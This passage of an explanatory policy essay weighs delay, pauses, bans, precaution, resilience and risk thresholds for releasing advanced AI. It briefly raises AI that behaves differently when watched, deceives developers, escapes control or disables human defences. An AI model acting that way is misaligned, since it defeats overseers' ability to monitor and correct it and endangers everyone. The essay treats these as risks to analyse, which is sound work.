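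More than 2 billion people would die of ordinary causes during those 38 years. The calculation also assumes that researchers keep making progress for decades, even if nobody builds the system they are trying to make safe. If progress stopped after 10 years, there would be no reason on either view to wait the remaining 28.

### Learning before an irreversible step

Waiting can help even if it doesn't make a system safer, because people may find out how dangerous the system is. Suppose nobody can lower the 4% risk in the invented case, but a year of testing has a 50% chance of exposing a fatal flaw if there is one, and the developer would then cancel the release. Testing would prevent half of the 320 million expected deaths, or 160 million, while about 31 million lives would be lost because of the delay.

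This information is valuable because extinction is irreversible. A school that adopts a bad AI tutor can drop it the next term, so it has less reason to wait for more evidence. Delay is also irreversible for the people who die during it, but society can reconsider each year whether to keep waiting.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes the ability to build AI safely, the ability to measure its risks, and the ability to hold back when necessary. Holding back for a year of testing is a way to measure the risks better.

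Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how fast an economy should adopt a powerful technology while people are still learning about its dangers. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Each sector using it then would have a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. The damage grows as the technology becomes more powerful.

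Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still to come. That chance falls from 20% to 13% after 10 such years, and to about 3% after 40. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare therefore lets the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and the most dangerous ones last. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%.

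Acemoglu and Lensman find that people should adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster, provided that a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth. They explain that faster improvement makes a disaster more damaging, and that a short delay matters less when the benefits will keep growing for a long time. When the damage is smaller, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

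The long adoption times also depend on the discount rate, which is 4% in the example. At that rate, permanent damage that starts at $1 a year and grows by 3.8% a year has a present value of $500, compared with $71 if it grows by 2.6%. With a discount rate of 6%, the same equations give full adoption after about 24 years for the faster technology and 31 years for the slower one. The 60-year figure is therefore weak evidence about how long to wait.

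A more important assumption is that people learn at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable because people can discover many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. If people learn mainly by using the technology, they will learn less during a general delay, and it may be better to try it in a few sectors where mistakes are easy to reverse.

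Their model fits AI-enabled disinformation or cyberattacks better than extinction, because after a disaster in the model, the economy carries on and many sectors go back to the old technology. The planner also learns about a technology from that technology's own record, whereas today's AI is a poor guide to later systems. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. If the decisive evidence arrives too late, as his title suggests, waiting will help only if researchers can learn what they need to know without building the dangerous system.

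### How a pause can backfire

Unlike the developer in the invented case, a real developer that waits might be overtaken by a more careless rival. Suppose the rival's system would have a 10% chance of killing everyone. The two-year wait saves 98 million lives on balance if no rival releases a system. If the rival releases its system at the end of the wait, the risk is 10% instead of 2%, which adds 640 million expected deaths. Waiting is therefore worse than releasing immediately if the chance of the rival doing this is above about 15%.

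Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early and nothing seems to happen, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a dangerously powerful authority, and a temporary ban could become permanent. Bostrom sees fewer of these problems when a leading company pauses by using up part of its lead, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But such a pause may be too short to achieve much.

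He lists what could go wrong but doesn't estimate how likely any of it is. Some of the dangers depend on how governments design the pause. For example, computing power might keep growing during a pause, causing AI to advance suddenly when it ends.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that this growth can also make AI safer. In its model, a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that starts a year late has four times as much. It can then follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. The sudden jump happens only if the laboratory uses the extra power to make its systems more capable.

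Gan also explains why slowing down can increase the risk. Some of the danger comes from each advance in capability, however long it takes, and some comes from every month a dangerous system is in use. Slower development leaves the danger from each advance unchanged but adds months of use. If nobody does extra safety work in that time, the total risk goes up.

The value of a delay therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan's main scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI that can do all software engineering takes 18 months to develop into AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, and there is a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk near 1% and, to prevent a rival from catching up, to delay development by no more than a year.

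To meet that limit, safety research has to cut the danger from the final system by a factor of 57. This would take about 17 months even if the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take about 34 months, longer than the 30 the laboratory has, and no policy could satisfy both limits.

If research is productive enough, the laboratory can do safety work first and then follow its original schedule. In the least productive case where Gan shows this plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years. These figures show how much could depend on safety research, but they are only as reliable as the forecasters' judgements they are based on.

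Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this rule in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In their simulations, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait to which Anthropic has committed delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

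Writing for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants an immediate pause in AI research to allow time for negotiations. If the talks fail, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China.

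Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks people can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. If a year or two of safety work is enough, a country can accept that delay on its own, but a delay of many years depends on its rivals waiting too.

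## Deciding when the probabilities are unknown

Jones's cutoffs and Bostrom's waiting times are useful only to someone who has a rough figure for the chance of disaster. Because the published figures are so unreliable, some people prefer rules that don't need them. These rules can lead to opposite decisions about AGI, depending on which outcomes they focus on and which side has to prove its case.

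### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes independently distinguished risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because he can calculate the odds. Someone guessing the price of copper 20 years from now faces uncertainty, because he has no scientific basis for assigning probabilities to the possible prices. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which a political scientist could name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it.

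Uncertainty can have bounds. Experts might not know how large a risk is but agree that it lies between 1% and 5%. For such cases Sunstein suggests breakeven analysis, which can show that one option is better across the whole range. In the invented case, 1.24 billion people would die of ordinary causes over 20 years if the developer never released the system. If the developer released it now, 620 million would die if all went well and 8 billion if it didn't. With a chance of disaster p, the two options are equal when

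(1 − p) × 620 million + p × 8 billion = 1.24 billion

which gives p = 8.4%. If the risk is between 1% and 5%, releasing now causes fewer expected deaths than never releasing, wherever in that range the true figure lies. If experts can say only that it is between 1% and 50%, the analysis settles nothing.

An old suggestion is to treat every possibility as equally likely when the probabilities are unknown. Sunstein calls this essentially arbitrary, and the result does depend on how the possibilities are divided. If they are "safe" and "deadly", each gets 50%, and never releasing the system looks far better. If someone divides "safe" into 20 kinds of success, according to which diseases the system cures, "deadly" becomes one possibility in 21, or 4.8%, and releasing the same system looks better.

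### Choosing by the worst outcome

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If we remove the percentages from the invented case, three possibilities remain: the system is already safe, it is deadly but two years of work would fix it, or it is deadly and two years would not be enough. The table shows deaths over 20 years, including those from ordinary causes.

| Option | Already safe | Deadly, but fixable in two years | Deadly, and not fixable in two years |
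|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 620 million | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Release in two years | 682 million | 682 million | 8.12 billion |
| Never release | 1.24 billion | 1.24 billion | 1.24 billion |

A developer who follows maximin never releases the system, because the worst outcome of never releasing, 1.24 billion deaths, is less bad than the worst outcome of any other option. The choice would be the same if the chance of disaster were one in a billion, or if a successful release would end ordinary deaths altogether. Maximin also ranks waiting two years below releasing now, because in the worst case 124 million people die of ordinary causes before the disaster. It does so even though waiting would save everyone if the fault turned out to be fixable.

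The result also depends on how one measures a bad outcome. If nobody released the system, 9.3 billion people would die of ordinary causes over 150 years. That is more than the disaster would kill, so maximin would favour immediate release. Extinction is the worst outcome over any period only if one counts the years of life lost or the generations that would never be born.

### Choosing what works under many assumptions

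A robust choice does tolerably well across many assumptions, even if it is not the best under any of them. None of the three options in the table is robust. Both kinds of release can kill everyone, and if the system is safe or fixable, never releasing it loses more than 550 million lives.

A fourth option, working on safety for two years and then releasing the system only if tests showed it was safe, does better. It would lead to 682 million deaths if the system was safe or fixable and 1.24 billion if it was not, at most 62 million more than the best result in each column. But if a deadly system can pass the tests, the worst outcome is again 8.12 billion deaths.

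Governments can look for robust policies in the same way. A low-regret policy is one that a government would not much regret if the danger turned out to be small. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist and Khan doubt that anyone knows how far automated AI research will speed up progress, but they think the possible consequences are serious enough to justify some preparation.

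### Precaution and the burden of proof

The precautionary principle is the rule that serious possible harm justifies restraint before anyone has proved the harm. One motive for it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, is that governments have often ignored early warnings and allowed damage they could have prevented.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, quotes well-known statements of the principle's weak and strong forms. The weak form, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, only bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong form comes from the Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998. It requires precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment,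 and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent "rather than the public".

In the invented case, the weak form would stop the developer from skipping cheap safety work on the grounds that nobody had proved the system dangerous. It wouldn't settle whether a two-year wait that leads to 62 million deaths is cost-effective. Under the strong form, the developer would have to prove the system safe before releasing it, whether now or in two years. Without that proof, the developer could never release it.

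A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears it, so a jury with a reasonable doubt has to acquit. The evidence about AGI may stay inconclusive for a long time, and while it does, whoever assigns the burden largely decides the outcome.

### Why developers might bear the burden

The precautionary argument against AGI is that extinction is possible, it would be irreversible, and the loss would have no limit, so developers should have to prove their systems safe before building or releasing them.

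The possibility of disaster has to be credible, because anyone can imagine a disaster resulting from anything. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, notes that nobody writes worried essays about malaria vaccines producing giant mosquitoes. The engineers who say their work might kill everyone are building nuclear bombs or modifying organisms, and the post argues that governments should regulate both carefully. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that AGI warrants concern because nobody knows how to ensure that AI smarter than people would behave as its developers intend.

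Irreversibility matters because societies usually learn to control a technology from its accidents, and nobody would be left to learn from one that caused human extinction. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, for example, governments tightened their rules for testing medicines.

The claim that the loss is unlimited is the weakest of the three. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* compares the debate to Pascal's argument for believing in God, in which even a small chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite gain. But suppose extinction is an infinite loss and AGI has even a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it, for example by stopping a pandemic. Then building AGI and refusing to build it both have infinite expected losses, and the calculation can't rank them. The precautionary argument doesn't need the loss to be infinite, since losing every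 future generation would still be an enormous loss. But if the loss is finite, a small enough chance of it could be worth taking, so the probability matters again.

Even if all three claims are true, they don't by themselves show that developers should bear the burden of proof. Bengio thinks that with so much at stake, people should have very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. He also points out that AI companies can profit from risks that everyone bears. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on governments that want to restrict AI. Neither developers nor governments could meet a demanding standard of proof at present.

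### The Statement on Superintelligence

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence turns the strong form of the principle into a policy with two conditions, scientific consensus and public support. It contains no probability, so people who put the risk of extinction at 1% can sign it as readily as those who put it at 90%, which may help explain its wide appeal. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including prominent figures from the political left and right.

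The signatories disagree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". In practice, the difference depends on how hard it would be to meet the conditions for lifting the prohibition. The statement sets no test for scientific consensus. The prohibition might last for generations if a handful of dissenting experts could block a finding of consensus, or end within a year if a government could choose the experts.

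### Yudkowsky and Soares's call for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also want a global ban, but their case doesn't rest on uncertainty. In their 2025 book, quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, they write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote with colleagues, argues that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability, that a superintelligent system is very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethal.

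*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, rejects the idea that building superintelligence now is a gamble with a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It concedes that a reckless government might accept those odds, but argues that building it now would be global suicide and that any government that understood this would want a treaty for its own protection. The treaty would need monitoring and strict enforcement, including military force against a country that insisted on going ahead. As precedents, the page cites eighty years of controlling nuclear weapons and the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025.

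Uncertainty still affects what the treaty would have to cover. The draft text in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) would forbid work that materially advances towards superintelligence, because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it. The same paper notes that Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now, but they argue for these two claims much less fully. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a detailed agreement, acknowledges that the political will for one does not yet exist.

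Military enforcement of a ban is hard to justify by precaution alone, because attacking a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war, which would also be a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares accept even war if it saves the human race. That position follows if they are right that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who put the risk at 5% would need to weigh it against the risk of war.

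### Precaution can forbid every option

Sunstein objects that the strong form of the principle offers no guidance, because every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk. In the invented case, a release might kill everyone, so the principle forbids it. Two years of waiting would allow 62 million avoidable deaths, and never releasing the system would allow 31 million more every year, so the principle forbids those options as well.

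He thinks people overlook this for psychological reasons. Losses matter more to them than gains of the same size, so a death caused by AI weighs more with them than a death for lack of a cure. They also tend to assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from new technology, though cancer is natural. And vivid dangers, such as the killer robots in films, come to mind more easily than familiar ones, such as the causes of the 170,000 deaths that occur every day.

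A defender could reply that the Wingspread wording covers activities, and declining to release a system isn't one. Many people do think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. The strong principle then clearly counts against release, but this result depends on the moral distinction between killing and failing to save, and defenders of the principle have to explain why that distinction should outweigh so many deaths. The weak form largely escapes Sunstein's objection because it forbids very little.

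### Precaution for catastrophes only

Another reply is to limit precaution to the worst harms. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose argument Sunstein describes, imagines a choice between two gambles. In the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it is sensible to choose the second gamble, because an extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

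Gardiner takes his conditions from John Rawls, who defended maximin for choices in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the other options. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, and he recommends precaution when all these conditions hold.

AGI fits two of these conditions well, because its risks have no reliable probabilities and hardly anyone could accept extinction. But many people care a great deal about what AGI might add. A patient with a fatal disease who gives up a possible cure loses far more than $50. If Aguirre is right that narrower AI can provide most of the benefits, we would lose much less by giving up AGI, and Gardiner's principle would support a ban more strongly. So the argument for precaution depends partly on how much medical research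 needs AGI.

Requiring a threat to be realistic also reintroduces a rough judgement of probability, because someone has to decide that a takeover by AI is realistic and an attack by giant mosquitoes is not.

Sunstein takes Gardiner's version much more seriously than the unrestricted principle, but he sees problems with it when avoiding the worst case requires great sacrifice, rules out a possible "miracle", or creates uncertain risks of its own. A permanent ban on AGI could do all three. His original objection also applies if refusing to build AGI could itself end in extinction, for instance through an engineered pandemic that only AGI could have stopped. Both choices then have the same worst outcome, so choosing between them requires some idea of how likely that outcome is under each.

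### Innovation unless someone shows harm

In the mid-2000s the philosopher Max More proposed the opposite rule, called the proactionary principle. It holds that people should be free to innovate and that anyone who wants to restrict them bears the burden of proof. More would allow restrictions only when a harm is severe and reasonably probable, and he wanted regulators to count the benefits that a restriction would prevent. Later advocates of acceleration have been blunter. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023 treats the precautionary principle as an enemy of progress and likens deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been delayed, to murder.

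The history of encryption supports More's rule. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recounts how the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it might help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. A strict burden of proof on the software's inventors might have delayed these uses.

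Under More's rule, the developer in the invented case would release the system now, because nobody could show in advance that it was likely to kill everyone. The rule works well when the first signs of harm come early enough to act on. If encryption had caused a crime wave, for example, governments could have restricted it again. But if the harm is extinction, proof would come too late. Bengio similarly replies to the accelerationists that a medical breakthrough that doubles life expectancy is not worth much if everyone may die to get it, so people should accept a later cure for cancer and use the time to control the risks. Jones's figures show that waiting is not always the better choice, since a planner like his would accept a risk of over 25% in return for halved mortality. But that conclusion also depends on knowing the probability of catastrophe, and More's rule lets the developer go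 ahead without an estimate of it.

### Reforming institutions and building resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that advocates of bans and of acceleration both expect superintelligence to transform the world by itself once somebody builds it, and so concentrate on how fast AI improves. Other people, they say, treat existing professions and regulations as fixed and try to make AI fit them. Kapoor and colleagues consider AI transformative but think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects. They want governments to reform the institutions that cause the delays.

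Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine, where AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years. They would look for ways to make testing faster, such as simulating some of it on computers, whereas an enthusiast may ignore the delay and a sceptic may only point it out. If that worked, people would get some of AGI's benefits sooner without any increase in AI's abilities, and fewer people would die because of a delay in building AGI.

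For the dangers, they favour resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. By the best guesses, the chain of steps in the attack on a power company had a 0.24% chance of killing more than 1,000 people. Keeping capable models away from criminals might halve the chance of the first step and reduce the total to 0.12%, but if the model leaked, the total would return to 0.24%. Better-protected control systems and backup generators might halve both the chance that the break-in succeeds and the chance that the blackout kills so many, which would reduce the total to 0.06%. Making the model harder for criminals to get as well would reduce it to 0.03%, and a leak would then raise it only to 0.06%, because the protections at the power company would remain.

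Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions are wrong. Some of the measures they discuss meet that standard much better than others.

| Policy | If people and organisations keep control of AI | If superintelligence could escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | helps | helps |
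| Publishing powerful models for anyone to use | spreads defences and limits concentration of power | may make the AI harder to control |
| Restricting who may build or obtain powerful models | concentrates power and relies on a single barrier | may help to contain the AI |

The resilience measures in the first row are cheap compared with a ban, but governments have been slow to adopt them, and they can't substitute for restrictions unless they are in place. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the delay partly on the US government's difficulty with ordinary policymaking, since resilience requires many agencies to pass rules, find money and cooperate. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American power, water and other essential services are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect them from the risks.

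### Harms that allow no recovery

Resilience works best when a disaster unfolds in stages. Someone who wants to cause a pandemic with AI's help still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and learn practical skills. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also stop attackers who don't use AI. If a pandemic started anyway, stockpiles of masks and vaccines could keep it from killing everyone. In such cases resilience can prevent extinction even if nobody predicted the exact cause.

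In the invented case, by contrast, any disaster happens on the day of release, so there would be no time to respond. A superintelligent system trying to defeat people would also have a reason to disable their defences first. Layered defences help much less against an opponent that can get through every layer the same way.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of catastrophe is by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also expect organisations to give AI important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, and they regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct.

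The asteroid comparison supports more research, but an AI system, unlike an asteroid, might behave differently when it is being watched. Its record on small decisions would then be misleading. People could also build AGI before the research is finished, whereas nobody could make the asteroid arrive sooner.

Publishing powerful models is the hardest of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals to reconcile with the risk of irreversible harm. They acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course, but no government can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

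## Setting a limit on acceptable risk

Neither precaution nor resilience gives a developer a way to judge whether a particular system is safe enough to release. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants face a similar problem and usually decide in advance how much risk to allow. This limit, called an acceptable-risk threshold, is a stated level of likelihood and severity above which an activity may not go ahead. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

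### Two limits and a duty

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sorts the risk from accidents at a nuclear site into three regions. If a person's yearly chance of death is above 1 in 10,000, the risk is unacceptable unless the circumstances are exceptional. If it is below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable. Anything in between is tolerable, which for ONR means that people will live with the risk to secure a benefit, as long as somebody controls it and keeps trying to reduce it. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the two thresholds are stricter, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

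These limits are mostly guidance that helps inspectors decide where to look hardest. In all three regions, the law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This means an operator has to add a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If a £2 million valve would prevent £1 million of expected harm, it would fail a simple cost-benefit test, but the operator might still have to fit it.

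ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, builds on an older British framework that sets the highest tolerable yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. Workers choose their jobs and are paid for them, while people who live near a plant may not have chosen the risk or earn anything from it. Brightmine's *R2P2*, a commentary on that framework, notes that people judge a risk partly by whether they chose it and can control their exposure.

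Koessler and colleagues found that regulators have mostly copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, and that few have systematically compared costs and benefits. Many limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

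### The nuclear limits applied to AGI

In the invented case, releasing the system now gives every person a 4% chance of dying that day, which is 400 times ONR's yearly limit for an individual. After two years of safety work, the chance is 2%, or 200 times the limit. Even if the developer spread the 2% over 20 years, arguing that one day's danger brings decades of benefit, the risk would be 1 in 1,000 a year. That would just meet the British limit for workers but would be ten times the limit for the public. ONR's draft also tells inspectors not to accept a short period of high risk just because the average over a longer period is low.

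The limits for large accidents are even harder to meet. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear rule under which the allowed probability falls with the square of the number of deaths. An accident that kills 10 people may have a yearly probability of at most 1 in 100,000, and one that kills 1,000 people at most 1 in a billion. If we extended the rule to 8 billion deaths, the limit would be about 1 in 64 billion trillion. No developer could demonstrate a risk that low, and the Dutch regulator did not design its rule for extinction.

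The duty to reduce risk also works differently when safety work delays a system that would save lives. A third year of work that lowered the risk from 2% to 1.7% would prevent 24 million expected deaths, but 31 million lives would be lost to the delay, so a simple count of lives favours releasing the system after two years. The nuclear test would still require the developer to wait, because a loss 1.3 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. That test makes much less sense here than when an operator's money is weighed against other people's lives, because here there are lives on both sides.

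Nuclear limits can be strict partly because a country that closes a nuclear plant can get electricity elsewhere. US regulators compared nuclear power with coal when they set their safety goals. In the invented case, though, nothing else would halve the number of deaths. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should always consider benefits when they set a limit, even if a company can't later use those benefits to justify exceeding it.

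### How regulators license drugs

Drug regulators ask whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who would take it, rather than setting a single limit on the chance of death for all drugs. A side effect that would rule out a headache pill may therefore be acceptable in a cancer treatment.

For example, the makers of the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab suspended sales in 2005 after a few patients developed a rare brain infection that often kills or disables. Researchers put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over 18 months of treatment. In 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration let the drug return under a restricted programme, because it greatly reduced relapses and some patients had few other options. A nuclear plant that exposed its neighbours to a comparable risk would exceed ONR's limit.

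If we treat the invented system as a drug for the whole population, the version with a 2% risk looks attractive. It lowers the average person's yearly chance of dying by 0.39 percentage points, which makes up for the initial danger in a little over five years. But the benefit varies widely between people. Someone with a 5% yearly chance of dying gains 2.5 points a year, which makes up for the danger in less than ten months. A healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07% chance gains 0.035 points a year, and at that rate she would need 57 years. Her risk will rise with age, so the true figure is lower, but she still has good reason to wait for a safer version. Unlike a doctor prescribing a drug, a developer can't release AGI for the first person without also exposing the 20-year-old to the risk.

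Drug regulators can also test before they decide. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 patients has a fatal reaction, regulators can be 95% confident that the risk of one is below about 1 in 1,000. If the drug turns out to be worse than they thought, they can withdraw it. Neither safeguard works for a system that might kill everyone on the day of release.

### Which model suits AGI

British rules for spaceflight combine elements of both approaches. According to the *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator*, a company that wants to launch a rocket must show that it has reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. The regulator must then decide separately whether the remaining risk to people not on board is acceptable.

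AI needs a similar division. Someone who asks a chatbot about his own illness is much like a patient, because he chooses to use it and most of the benefit and risk is his. Someone who dies in a pandemic that a stranger designed with AI is more like a person hit by falling rocket debris. Catastrophic risks mostly fall on people who had no choice, so the nuclear approach suits them better. A public authority would set a ceiling on the risk, and developers would have to keep reducing the risk even once it was below the ceiling.

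The nuclear numbers, though, are a poor guide to where that ceiling should be. Many bystanders would gain far more from AGI than they do from a power station or a rocket, and a limit that ignored this could lead to more deaths than it prevented. The drug approach is better because it includes those gains. But it usually relies on the patient's consent, and bystanders have not necessarily consented to a risk just because they would benefit greatly.

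### Capability thresholds

AI companies use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards, and rarely set limits on risk itself. Jackson and colleagues quote the cyber thresholds in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "High" level if, for example, it can automate a whole cyberattack against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

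Capabilities are easier to test than risks. For example, a simulated attack like the one GPT-6.2 Astra carried out can help show whether a model has reached one of these levels. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies often consider whether a capability could cause a disaster but not how likely that is, which can make a threshold too strict, because other things may prevent the harm.

They suggest deriving capability thresholds from a limit on risk. The invented attack on a power company shows how this could work. The best guesses for its four steps were 40% for getting the model, 20% for trying to break in, 30% for succeeding and 10% for a deadly blackout, or 0.24% in all. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 0.1%. If the other three guesses stay the same, the risk reaches the limit when break-ins succeed 12.5% of the time, because

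40% × 20% × 12.5% × 10% = 0.1%

The company would therefore have to add safeguards to any model that raises criminals' success rate above 12.5%. If the rate is 30%, the safeguards must cut the chance that criminals get the model from 40% to about 17%.

The right threshold also depends on conditions outside the company. If twice as many criminal groups start attacking power companies, the threshold should fall from 12.5% to 6.25%, even though the model hasn't changed. A company that doesn't monitor such changes can stay below its own threshold while the danger doubles. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies, and ten scored 10% or less on monitoring changes of this kind, such as attackers becoming more capable.

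### How small additions become a large risk

Companies have good reason to measure marginal risk, the danger a new model adds to what already exists. Withholding a model protects nobody if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's.

The difficulty is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is 1%, five companies each release two models a year, and the first release adds 0.1 percentage points to that chance. The table compares the results if each later release also adds 0.1 points or instead raises the existing risk by a tenth.

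| Releases so far | Yearly risk if each adds 0.1 points | Yearly risk if each adds a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 2% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 3% | 6.7% |
| 30 | 4% | 17.4% |

After three years, the risk has risen to four times its original level in the first case and 17 times in the second, and every company can truthfully report that its latest model made little difference. A rule that no release may add more than 0.2 points would never block a release in the first case and would first block the ninth release in the second. A limit of 2% on the total risk would block the eleventh release in the first case and the eighth in the second.

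*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. It finds that companies compare their models with many baselines, including human performance, the world before a certain date, their own previous model and their competitors' models. A similar principle in European transport requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing ones. That works well when a new train replaces an old one, because the standard can only stay the same or improve. But a new AI model usually adds to those already available, and criminals can choose whichever is most dangerous.

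A fixed baseline would prevent the drift. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses one for a single danger, AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. The test is whether a team would have to recruit such an expert if it lacked that AI and had, for example, only the best models of 2023. Later releases can't make that comparison more lenient.

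### Why Anthropic dropped its absolute limit

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned that commitment. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow some of those industry recommendations only if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

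The argument is reasonable for a single company, but any company could use it to justify going ahead. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that honesty about these constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, so the original promise was less binding than many people thought.

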